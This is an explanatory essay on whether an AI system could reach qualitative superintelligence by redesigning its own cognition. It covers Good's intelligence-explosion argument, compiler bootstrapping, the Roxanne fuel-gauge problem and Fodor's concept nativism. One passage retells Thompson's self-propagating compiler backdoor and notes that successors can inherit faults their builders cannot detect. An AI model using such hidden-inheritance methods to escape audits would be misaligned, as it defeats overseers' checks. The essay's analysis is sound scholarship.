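# Whether an AI system could become qualitatively superintelligent by redesigning its own cognition

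## The claim and the three objections to it

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes itself or builds a replacement, and each improvement makes the system better at producing further ones. Since the 1960s people have discussed this process as a possible route to superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human. The best-known forecast of this kind is the singularity hypothesis. As the philosopher David Thorstad describes it, artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, their intelligence grows at an accelerating rate, and they soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than their creators. Some forecasters also suppose that a general-purpose AI could redesign its own thinking until it had kinds of thought it lacked at the start. Critics doubt this further claim for three main reasons.

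A program can change itself without improving recursively. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection but doesn't get better. A genetic algorithm, which breeds variants of a solution and keeps the fittest, improves its results but doesn't change its method of improving them. Gains of this sort tend to run out. A program that speeds up other programs can work on its own source code, and Yampolskiy suggests it might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second and nothing after a few more. He knew of no working software that improved recursively. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, still found no deployed system that had convincingly done so.

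Recent papers often use the term more loosely. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version in later work and later improvement. Compounding makes the idea attractive, but this definition does not require it.

### Good's argument

The classic argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument itself takes him one sentence. Written out in steps, it runs:

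1. People build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which it surpasses every human.
3. So it can design better machines than any human can. Since humans designed it, that includes machines better than itself.
4. Each better machine is in turn a better designer, so the step repeats.
5. So machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

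Good left much of steps 3 and 4 unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers filled them in later, in *The Singularity* (2010). Step 4 assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis". He thought this was the argument's most crucial assumption and the most promising target for objections. If a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

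None of the five steps mentions a new kind of thought. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs a sixth step, that some machines in the series can think kinds of thought that the first machine could not. This ability is different from being better at design, and Good did not argue that one leads to the other, though he hinted at it when he wrote of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But he also thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, which sounds more like more of the same kind of mind than a different kind.

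A second version of the argument in Chalmers shows what the sixth step requires. It replaces the general notion of intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, because a system with more of it can build systems with still more. H is some other capacity that people care about, such as a kind of reasoning. If G explodes, H explodes too, provided that large enough increases in G always produce increases in H. Chalmers stresses that whether this correlation holds is a substantive question for any given H. If G is skill at designing AI systems and H is the ability to form new kinds of thought, successive systems might keep getting better at AI design for a long time without any increase in H.

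### Speed, numbers and quality

*Forms of Superintelligence*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), describes three ways a mind could surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A software copy of a brain running at ten thousand times the biological rate could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our means of communication but a million times our population. If one person in ten billion has the talent of Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once.

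Quality superintelligence is harder to picture because nobody has met a mind above the human range. Bostrom illustrates it with the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Raw computing power does not seem to explain that gap, because elephant and whale brains probably have more of it than ours. Collective effort does not explain all of it either, because small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many abilities that chimpanzees fail to develop even under intensive human training. Bostrom concludes that much of the difference comes from the architecture of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above chimpanzees.

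The disputed claim is about qualitative superintelligence, meaning a mind that can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even with more time or more people. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, adds that such a mind need not be better or faster at the things humans can already do. Because the definition says "in practice", it does not require thoughts that are beyond human reach in principle.

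Murray Shanahan draws the line more strictly in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), where the greater mind must not be attainable simply by making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. The fast brain copy and MegaEarth both fail this test. But Bostrom holds that any form of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to create the others, so a very fast but otherwise human-like AI might design a mind that passes. The size condition is more problematic. Human brains are about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, and if size accounted for most of the human advantage, the human-chimpanzee comparison, which is the standard illustration of a difference in quality, would itself fail Shanahan's test.

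The claim also requires that intelligence above the human level be possible. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, which no mind can improve on, and that intelligence in general may have an upper bound too. He doubts that humans are already close to such a bound, though he cannot rule it out.

### What a system could redesign

Most of the systems now in question are language models or agents built around one. A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It computes these probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are called its weights. A large model has many billions of them. They start at random values, so the first predictions are worthless. The training program then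 feeds in real text and measures how far each prediction was from the token that actually came next. It calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions that would have, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to the method of least squares and to the astronomer Carl Friedrich Gauss, who adjusted the parameters of a predictor to fit noisy observations. His calculations led to the rediscovery of the dwarf planet Ceres in 1801.

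Developers then train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weights usually stay fixed after that, which is why *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls language models "fundamentally static". Nobody writes the weights by hand, and nobody can read a concept off a single weight, so a language model that tried to redesign its own thinking would not have readable instructions to edit.

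An AI system could begin with easier changes. The table lists changes from shallow to deep, with examples from Ren and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

| What the system changes | What that is | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The instructions and other text that the model receives with a task | Self-Refine: a model criticises its own draft and revises it |
| Memory | Notes, past attempts and reusable skills that the agent keeps outside the weights | SkillRL: an agent builds up a library of skills |
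| Scaffold | All the code, prompts, tools and memory around the model that turn it into an agent | Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent rewrites its own code |
| Weights | The numbers that training sets | GENOME: evolutionary operations on a small set of add-on weights |
| Architecture | The layout of the network, through which the numbers flow | Neural architecture search: a program tries out alternative layouts |
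| Learning rule | The procedure that turns errors into changes of the weights | A 1993 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber: a network learns to modify its own weights |

Changes to the scaffold are quick and easy to undo, as Ren and colleagues note, while changes to the weights take longer and last. Zhang and colleagues count the scaffold's code as a deeper layer than the weights, but for a question about kinds of thought, it seems better to count the weights as deeper. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) helps explain why. It treats a self-improving agent as frozen weights *W* paired with a scaffold *C* that the agent may rewrite. Rewriting *C* can widen the range of things the agent can do. But for given weights there is plausibly a best value that any scaffold could achieve, *V\*(W)*, and once new rewrites no longer widen the range, the agent levels off at or below that value. To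 keep improving without limit, the agent would have to raise *V\*(W)* by changing the weights or the architecture, and its evaluation would have to develop alongside. However, *V\*(W)* could be very high, and the same paper warns against taking frozen weights as sufficient evidence that an agent has stopped expanding its range.

### The objections

According to the objection from missing concepts, a system can only look for redesigns it can describe using concepts it already has. It can combine these concepts in new ways, but combining them never produces a primitive concept, one that is not made up of other concepts the thinker has. Critics conclude that the system might think faster and further without gaining expressive power, the set of things it can state, however long the statement.

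The circularity objection is about how the system chooses a successor, meaning the changed or newly built system that one round of self-improvement produces. To keep a better successor, the system must recognise that it is better, but it can judge only with its present abilities. If those are the abilities it is trying to surpass, it cannot tell an improvement from a mistake.

According to the objection from external information, greater intelligence depends on facts about the world, and thinking only rearranges what a system already contains. In a closed loop, where nothing enters from outside after the start, a system could at most work out what its starting information implies. To get further, it would need external signals, meaning data, measurements, test results or human judgement that it did not produce itself.

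The three objections dispute different parts of the argument. A critic who raises the missing-concepts objection can accept all five of Good's steps and deny only the sixth. The circularity objection also challenges step 4, because a machine that cannot recognise a better machine has no reliable way to produce a series of them. For Yampolskiy, the field's fundamental open problem is whether a system of any capability can intentionally invent a more capable one. He also reports the complaint that the process needs more than human ability to start, a kind of "Catch 22", and that some critics speak of a "bootstrap fallacy". If the objection about external information is right, Good's explosion remains possible, but a machine could not bring it about by thought alone. Yampolskiy lists recursive improvement in an isolated system as an unsettled possibility. Hutter suspects, with less confidence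 than he has on other points, that there is a limit to what any amount of thinking can extract from limited information.

Two of the objections are also linked, because answering the charge of circularity may mean conceding the point about information. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) observe in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that judging one version of a system better than another always depends on some evaluator, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a trained judge or a person. A system can avoid circularity by relying on an evaluator outside itself, but that evaluator's verdicts are then external signals. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which is judged by a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study the bounded kind.

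### What different kinds of evidence can show

Each of the three objections is a claim that something is impossible. One clear success would therefore be stronger evidence than many failures, since a later system might succeed where earlier ones failed. But a single success might not count against all three objections. If an AI system gained a new concept with the help of laboratory data, that would be evidence against the first objection but not the third.

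Philosophical arguments can show what a conclusion depends on. Chalmers says he breaks even speculative arguments into premises for this reason, so that an opponent can see exactly what to deny and what denying it would commit them to. Such arguments cannot fully settle whether a premise about concepts is true of minds, let alone of machines, because that is partly a matter of fact.

Animals, children and the history of science provide facts of that sort. A species without mathematics somehow acquired it, as many children do. These cases show that thinkers can gain concepts they once lacked, if that is the right description of what happened. They are much less useful as evidence about closed loops, because survival tested the results of evolution, and children learn from parents, teachers and the world around them.

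A theorem covers every system that meets its conditions, including systems nobody has built, but it can be difficult to show that a particular system meets them. Zhang and colleagues construct a program that can simulate its own source code, but they note that its existence does not by itself establish that current language models contain such a mechanism. Impossibility theorems should be applied with the same care, because many of them concern what a system can do with unlimited time and memory, while qualitative superintelligence depends on what minds can do in practice.

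An experiment on an AI system shows what that system did under one evaluator. A major advantage of such experiments is that researchers can track what came in from outside the system. It is harder to tell whether the system gained a new ability, because a higher score may instead mean that it found a better way to draw out what the model could already do. Zhang and colleagues describe the choice between these interpretations as contested.

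Reports from AI developers concern the most capable systems, to which outsiders have little access. Chen and colleagues warn of a censoring effect, because industrial practice is visible only through what the laboratories publish, and the gap is widest for the most advanced work. They took some of their vocabulary from an essay by the developer Anthropic but declined to use the essay as evidence. That seems right for a company's account of its own research progress, though it would be too strict for a mathematical proof, which other people can check whoever publishes it.

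## What "bootstrapping" means and how far the comparison holds

People who expect an AI system to redesign itself often say it would bootstrap. The word comes from the image of a person rising off the ground by pulling on their own bootstraps, which is impossible. But in computing, bootstrapping is routine and works. Philosophers use the word for a kind of bad reasoning, and psychologists use it for one way children may acquire number concepts. The comparison can therefore make self-redesign look either ordinary or absurd. Asking where the added capability came from in each case helps to judge how much the comparison is worth.

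### How a compiler comes to compile itself

A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into machine code, which a processor can execute. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, and the usual C compilers were originally written in C. A C compiler written in C can't run until another C compiler has translated it. To get started, someone writes a small, crude compiler in another language, or directly in machine code, that can handle just enough C to translate the full compiler's source. After that, each version of the compiler can build the next one.

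The starting tool can be tiny. GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes a chain of more than 22,000 packages in a free software system that begins with a single 357-byte program, hex0. A byte can hold one letter, so hex0 is shorter than a short paragraph of English. It turns typed digits into the bytes they stand for, and its first task is to build a copy of itself from a text of such digits. According to the GNU Guix manual, hex0 then builds a second tool, hex1, and several more tools follow before Mes, which includes a C compiler. From there the developers can build the rest of the system in the ordinary way.

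The growth in this chain is real, but at every stage people supply the source text of the next tool, and the current tool only translates it. Nearly everything the finished system can do comes from those texts rather than from the initial 357 bytes, and without them hex0 would only turn digits into bytes.

Self-compilation also has a different aim from self-improvement. The developers of GCC, a widely used collection of compilers, build it in three stages. An existing compiler builds the new one, the new compiler rebuilds itself from the same source, and the resulting compiler does so again. The second and third builds should be identical, as GCC's *Makefile Targets* explains, because a working compiler should give the same output regardless of which compiler built it. A reply on GCC's help list, *Is configure (with bootstrap) same as configuring in three build directories*, adds that the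 third build is useless if nobody makes this comparison. The procedure has therefore succeeded when another round changes nothing, whereas another round of recursive self-improvement is supposed to produce something better.

Some compilers make the programs they translate run faster. When such a compiler works on its own code, the gains soon run out, as in Yampolskiy's example. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects his 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He points out that an optimising compiler must not change what a program computes. If it compiles itself, the result is the same compiler running faster, but no better at optimising.

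He allows one exception. A compiler that searches for possible speed-ups until its time runs out will find more of them once it runs faster. But if the first pass makes it 20% faster and each later gain is a fifth of the one before, the total never exceeds 25%, a ceiling like the one in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains. In general, if the first gain is *g* and each later gain is *k* times the previous one, the total is

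*g* + *gk* + *gk*² + … = *g* / (1 − *k*), as long as *k* is less than 1.

If *g* and *k* are both 0.2, the sum is 0.25. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. Chalmers's proportionality thesis amounts to assuming that *k* does not fall below 1, and compilers provide no evidence for this.

### The number that Thompson had to look up

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, worked through a case in which a self-compiling compiler is missing one fact. Some characters have no visible mark, so C programmers write them as a backslash and a letter. The pair `\n` stands for the start of a new line, and the compiler has to replace it with the number the computer uses for that character.

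Instead of this number, the compiler's source contains a rule equivalent to "if the letter after the backslash is n, return `\n`". The rule looks empty as a definition, but it works because the compiler that translates it already contains the number and copies it into the new compiler.

Thompson then supposes that he wants to add `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab:

1. He writes the matching rule: if the letter is v, return `\v`.
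2. He tries to compile it and gets an error message, because the existing compiler has no number for `\v`.
3. He looks up the vertical tab on a chart of ASCII, a standard that assigns numbers to characters, and finds that it is 11.
4. He changes the rule to "if the letter is v, return 11". The existing compiler can translate this.
5. He installs the new compiler and changes the rule back to `\v`, which now compiles without trouble.

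From then on, the number 11 no longer appears in this rule, yet every later version of the compiler has the value. Thompson said this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. Someone supplies the number once, and afterwards the compiler can use the self-referring definition.

The self-referring definition only preserves a value that someone has already supplied. If Thompson had misread the chart and typed 12, later compilers would have inherited 12, and the final source would have looked the same. Analyzing the source could not have revealed the right number, because the number is a convention and the standard could have used a different one. The objection about external information is plainly correct for facts of this kind.

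A program can work out some other missing values for itself. If it lacks the value of pi, it can calculate as many digits as it has time for, because the definition of a circle determines the value. It may even be able to find a value set by convention without being told it. ASCII has only 128 codes, so a program could send each one to a printer in turn until the paper moved in the right way. It would still need an external signal, in this case the printer's behaviour.

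The example does much less to answer the missing-concepts objection. In step 4, the old compiler could already handle the number 11 and lacked only the fact that 11 was the code for a vertical tab. A missing primitive concept would be like a number that the old compiler couldn't represent at all, and Thompson's example doesn't cover that case.

Thompson told the story to introduce a more worrying one. He altered a C compiler so that it compiled the Unix login program to accept a password he knew. A second alteration inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled its own source code. He could then delete both from the source, and they would survive in every later compiler descended from the altered one. A person who read all the source code would find nothing wrong. The three-stage comparison used for GCC would not reveal the problem either, since the second and third compilers would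 contain the same hidden code and match. A successor can therefore inherit a fault that its builder cannot detect, at least while the builder relies on tools that carry the fault.

### Engelbart's tools for making tools

Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, applied the idea of bootstrapping to organisations. In a 1962 paper he proposed using computers to enlarge people's ability to deal with difficult problems. Building better tools was one of those problems, so a team could use its tools to improve them. He later distinguished between ordinary work, improving how that work gets done, and improving how the improving gets done, and he expected the third to make progress accelerate. He founded a Bootstrap Institute and was still presenting the idea in 1998, in a talk at a Stanford symposium published as Engelbart and Rulifson's *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (1999).

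In the 2008 debate, Hanson treated Engelbart as a test case for forecasts of runaway AI. He imagined a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and continues until its costs are low enough that it could dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that such cycles exist, but he thought they usually run out quickly and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

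Engelbart came closer to UberTool than anyone else Hanson knew of. He understood early what computers could do for people who build computer tools, and he led a skilled team for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. He doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool is implausible, anyone should believe that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, could do the same thing.

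Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools were not recursive enough. A word processor makes it easier to type and rearrange sentences, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences, and a word processor doesn't change how the brain does that. If Engelbart overestimated typing's share of the work tenfold, an expected gain of 20% was really 2%. Engelbart's team also depended on the rest of the world for most of its progress. If a group produces 1% of the advances it uses and becomes 50% more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only 0.5%. In the formula above, *k* was far below 1. Yudkowsky thought things would have gone differently if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, or if UberTool had itself been a mind that could take over more and more of the work done by the rest of the world.

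This is a good explanation of why Engelbart's team didn't pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but a weaker reason to expect that a self-redesigning AI would. Hanson asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, when many innovations have widened the range of things people can change. Yudkowsky's example of a more recursive system was EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s. It could modify its rules of thumb, including the rules for modifying rules, but it eventually stopped improving, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, by which he meant abstract knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. Lenat had a different explanation, which Hanson found plausible and which led Lenat to Cyc, a project to give a computer a large store of common-sense knowledge.

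The two men agreed that Engelbart's loop relied on a great deal of outside input, but disagreed about whether a different kind of system could do without it. We can't settle this from Engelbart's career, because the minds in his loop were human and his tools didn't change them much.

### The driver and the fuel gauge

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, bootstrapping is something that ought not to work. The standard example, which the philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000, concerns a driver named Roxanne. She believes whatever her fuel gauge indicates, though she has never checked whether it is reliable. In fact it is. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out her reasoning roughly as follows:

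1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge is right.
4. Roxanne repeats this on many days, with various readings, and the gauge is right every time.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On this theory, Roxanne's reliable eyesight justifies step 1 and the reliable gauge justifies step 2. The rest is ordinary deduction and induction. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that Roxanne can establish the reliability of her gauge by reading it over and over, which strikes most philosophers as absurd. Forbidding the induction in step 5 doesn't solve the problem. As Titelbaum notes, if Roxanne already knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, a single reading would let her conclude that it was always right.

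The difficulty extends beyond reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that it affects any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before a person has reason to think the source reliable. A theory could avoid the difficulty by requiring that reason first, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, James van Cleve argued that theories with this requirement seem to lead to widespread scepticism. A person would need grounds for trusting their eyes before using them, and those grounds would have to come from another source that also needed grounds.

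Titelbaum explains what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning by appealing to an old idea that an investigation cannot support a conclusion if it could not have undermined it. Before Roxanne looks at the gauge, she knows that she will record a match whatever it reads. Titelbaum calls this a "no-lose investigation" and illustrates it with a king who has heard that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. The king orders Giacomo to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has any and with convincing inventions if he has none. Giacomo is a ladies' man and all his stories are true, but the king learns nothing about the rumour because he would have heard such stories either way.

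A little probability theory makes the same point. Evidence changes the odds that a gauge is reliable according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a match if the gauge is reliable ÷ chance of a match if it is not).

Under Roxanne's procedure a match is certain in both cases, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. She could instead measure the fuel with a dipstick. If a reliable gauge always agrees with the dipstick and a broken one agrees by chance one time in five, each match multiplies the odds by 5. Three matches multiply them by 125 if the chance agreements are independent.

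Philosophers have proposed several other replies. Jonathan Weisberg blames epistemic feedback, which occurs when a conclusion is more probable given a person's intermediate beliefs than given the evidence from which the person derived them. Roxanne's beliefs about the tank make the gauge seem more reliable than the readings alone do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that banning feedback, no-lose investigations, or both might rule out her reasoning without leading to scepticism, and it cites *Proper bootstrapping*, by Douven and Kelp, as one proposal of the no-lose kind. Another option is to deny that justification always carries over from a set of beliefs to everything they imply. Roxanne may be justified in believing the tank is full while she considers only cases in which the gauge works, but lose that justification once she asks whether it works.

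A reliabilist can also accept the result. Vogel gave three reasons not to, and Weisberg argued that one of them fails. Briesen (2013), in *Reliabilism, bootstrapping, and epistemic circularity*, argues that the other two fail as well. Even if Briesen is right and Roxanne is justified, her method would not have warned her about a broken gauge. A system choosing between a good successor and a bad one needs that kind of warning.

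### When checking oneself is informative

The circularity objection assumes that a system which judges a successor with its present abilities is in Roxanne's position. This is sometimes true, as when the only test is whether the successor agrees with the system on questions where the system may be wrong. Agreement then shows very little. But a test that relies on the system's own abilities does not always have a guaranteed result. Titelbaum doubts that circularity is always vicious, since people's trust in their senses seems to rest partly on what they learned through those senses before.

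A check is useful to the extent that its result would be different if something were wrong. A second dial connected to the same faulty sensor adds nothing, because both dials would be wrong together. The dipstick helps because its errors have different causes. Titelbaum complains that philosophers say very little about what "independent" means here, but asking whether the errors have different causes is a workable test in practice. Thinkers can also check their own work independently. A student who solves an equation can substitute the answer back into it and find a mistake without anyone else's help. When a language model grades its own answers, the value of the grades depends largely on whether it makes the same mistakes in grading as in answering.

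Even a single gauge's readings can reveal that it is faulty. To exclude this from the example, Titelbaum has to suppose that Roxanne's brother drives the car or partly fills the tank each day, so that the readings show no pattern. Without the brother, she might notice that the needle had risen on a day when nobody bought fuel. She could also test the gauge by predicting that the engine will run until the needle reaches "empty" and then driving until it stops. The first check compares the readings with something else she knows, and the second compares them with a new observation.

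Comparing compilers works similarly. A mismatch between GCC's second and third stages shows that something is wrong, but the check misses any fault that both stages share, such as Thompson's backdoor. Internal checks can therefore catch some errors without an external signal, but a system that relies on them alone may pass its blind spots on to its successors.

Roxanne's problem differs from a self-improving machine's in another way. Her gauge was reliable all along, despite her bad reasoning. Similarly, a successor could be better than its predecessor even if the predecessor had no good reason to think so. The circularity objection allows for a lucky improvement, but it bears on whether a system could keep choosing improvements over mistakes, generation after generation.

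### Whether the seed must be fed

The compiler chain refutes one simple argument against self-redesign, that a system can never give rise to anything more complicated than itself. The chain starts with a 357-byte program and ends with a complete operating system, though people had to add thousands of pages of work along the way. The mathematician John von Neumann had already suggested that machines above a certain threshold of complexity could produce machines more complicated than themselves.

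Other series of this kind may not depend on people in this way. Compilers do because they only translate programs and cannot decide what the next program should be. An AI system that can write software could make that decision and write its successor's source code. The history of compilers cannot show whether the system would then run short of anything, because no compiler has written the source code of its successor.

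Self-sufficiency also comes in degrees. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky says that a self-replicating factory might make 25%, 90% or even 99% of its own parts and still need a single expensive computer chip from outside. Similarly, a self-improving AI could produce almost everything it needed for its next version but still need one measurement that it couldn't replace with reasoning.

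## The philosophical argument that a mind cannot reach concepts it lacks

A system that lacks a concept may have no way to describe what is missing, whereas it could at least ask for a missing measurement. The best-known argument that nobody can learn a wholly new concept comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who gave it in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and strengthened it in *LOT 2* (2008). Few philosophers or psychologists accept his conclusion, but critics have never agreed on where the argument goes wrong. Fodor was writing about human minds, so anyone using his argument against self-redesigning machines has to adapt it first.

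### Fodor's argument of 1975

Fodor held that people think in an inner language, the language of thought, which is different from any spoken language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, part of his case was that a person can learn a spoken language only if they already have this inner one. That raises the question of whether the inner language can grow through learning.

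Fodor illustrated the problem with a common type of psychology experiment, retold in *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002). An experimenter chooses a concept, say green, and gives it a made-up name, "flurg". The subject sorts cards into flurg and not flurg, and after each card the experimenter tells her whether she was right. She may first guess that "flurg" means circular, then drop that guess when a red circle turns out not to be flurg. Eventually she guesses that it means green and gets every card right. She has learned what "flurg" means, but she could guess its meaning only because she already had the concept of green.

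Fodor thought that all concept learning would have to work like this:

1. A person learns a concept by forming hypotheses about what it applies to and testing them against experience.
2. She can state a hypothesis only in concepts that she already has.
3. If the new concept is a combination of those concepts, she could already express it, so her expressive power stays the same.
4. If the new concept is primitive, no combination of her concepts is equivalent to it, so she cannot state the hypothesis that she would need to confirm.
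5. So learning cannot increase expressive power.

Amini (2023), in *Fodor on Concepts and Language*, states the conclusion in terms of languages, saying that nobody can learn one more expressive than a language they already know. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare this with the programming language Python. No program written in Python will let Python express anything it could not express before. Testing hypotheses can raise or lower a learner's confidence in each one, but it cannot add a new one to the set. Rule and Piantadosi extend the reasoning to neural networks, where the layout of a network determines which settings of the weights are possible and training only selects among them.

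Step 1 is the premise most open to doubt. Fodor accepted that a blow to the head, a drug or brain surgery might in principle give someone a new concept. He would not call this learning, because the cause is unrelated to what the concept is about, as it would be if someone acquired the concept of Saturn by seeing a swan for the first time. In learning, experience has to provide evidence about the concept, and hypothesis testing was the only process Fodor could think of in which it does.

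### Why Fodor extended the argument to every concept

Step 3 allows people to learn concepts that combine others, such as that of a purple accordion. In 1981 Fodor argued that this allows for very little learning, because hardly any concept that people express with a single word is a combination of other concepts. For example, he argued that "to paint" doesn't mean "to cover with paint", because an exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint without painting them. Adding that a person must do the covering doesn't fix the definition, since someone who kicks over a bucket of paint has not painted their shoes. Requiring an intention doesn't fix it either, since Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. Fodor concluded that most such concepts are primitive and therefore innate,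 notoriously including the concept of a carburettor, though he added that he was not convinced himself.

By 2008 Fodor thought he had been too cautious, and that it made no difference whether a concept was primitive. Suppose someone tries to learn the concept *green or triangular* by testing hypotheses. She has to consider the hypothesis that it applies to things that are green or triangular. To do that she must think of things as green or triangular, so she must already have the concept. So nobody can get a concept by testing hypotheses, and since Fodor still held that nothing else counts as learning, he concluded that concepts cannot be learned.

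Fodor still allowed that people can acquire new concepts. In his 2008 account, a person first learns a stereotype, a summary of what a kind of thing is usually like, and the brain then turns the stereotype into a concept through a purely biological process. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reply that this is inconsistent. If all learning is hypothesis testing, a person would need the stereotype before she could learn it. If people learn stereotypes some other way, perhaps they can learn concepts that way too. Whether or not Fodor's account of the brain is right, his argument has an important consequence for machines, because even its strongest form allows a thinker to acquire new concepts through a physical process that is not reasoning.

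### Applying the argument to a machine's successor

To support the missing-concepts objection, the argument has to be about design instead of learning. The table gives a version with four steps.

| Step | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| 1. A system produces a successor by stating possible designs and testing them. | Partly. It could also use a process whose results nobody states in advance. |
| 2. It can state a design only in concepts that it already has. | Yes. |
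| 3. A successor built to such a design can have only those concepts and their combinations. | No. A design can describe the parts of a machine without describing its concepts. |
| 4. So no successor has more expressive power than the original system. | Only if step 3 does. |

Step 3 is the weakest. Suppose someone who has never heard of zebras copies out, number by number, the weights of a network that recognises them. She needs only the concepts of a number and of a position in a list, and her copy will recognise zebras as well as the original does. Unlike a hypothesis about a concept, which has to contain that concept, a design for a network can consist entirely of numbers.

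Step 1 also fails to describe how people build AI systems now. Developers who train a language model don't specify beforehand what it will come to represent. A defender of Fodor could answer that the model's architecture fixed all the possible settings of its weights in advance. That is true, but only in the way that an alphabet fixes all possible novels. A system that can change its own architecture is not even limited to one set of possible settings.

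Fodor's argument was not meant to cover a mind that acquires concepts by redesigning itself. In the first premise of their step-by-step version, Laurence and Margolis set aside "miracles or futuristic super-science", and they mention futuristic neurosurgery as one way to acquire a concept without learning it. The equivalent of that surgery would be routine for a machine that can edit its own weights.

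The comparison with surgery does raise a real difficulty, because random brain surgery would almost never produce a useful concept, and random changes to a network's weights rarely improve it. A self-redesigning machine needs a process that finds good changes much more often than chance, even though it cannot specify in advance which concept it is looking for. Training is such a process, as long as something scores the results. Searching efficiently and recognising a good result are therefore bigger problems for a machine than stating the new concept. The circularity objection concerns whether the machine can recognise a good result.

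### What AND, OR and NAND can express

Some concepts are impossible for a system to express, while others are expressible but very hard to find. A small example from logic shows the difference exactly. A bit is a value that is either true or false. AND combines two bits and gives true if both are true. OR combines two bits and gives true if at least one is true. NOT reverses a single bit.

A learner whose only primitive concepts are AND and OR can never express NOT, however it combines them. If one input of an AND or an OR changes from false to true, the output either stays the same or also changes from false to true. The same holds for any combination of ANDs and ORs, because each one either blocks the change or passes it on in the same direction. NOT changes its output from true to false when its input changes from false to true, so no such combination can be equivalent to it. More time,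 more memory or more copies of the learner would make no difference. Fodor's conclusion is correct for this learner, as long as it can only combine the concepts it has.

By contrast, a learner whose only primitive is NAND can express every Boolean function, meaning every rule that assigns true or false to each combination of some number of bits. NAND gives false if both inputs are true, and true otherwise. Applied to two copies of the same bit, it works as NOT. Reversing its output gives AND, and reversing both of its inputs gives OR. To express a rule, the learner lists the combinations for which the rule gives true, describes each one using AND and NOT, and joins the descriptions with OR.

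That list can be very long. For example, the parity of 20 bits is true if an odd number of them are true. Half of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of 20 bits, or 524,288, have an odd number of true bits. The list needs a separate term for each of these, because a term that covered more than one combination would have to leave out at least one bit, and it would then also cover a combination with an even number of true bits.

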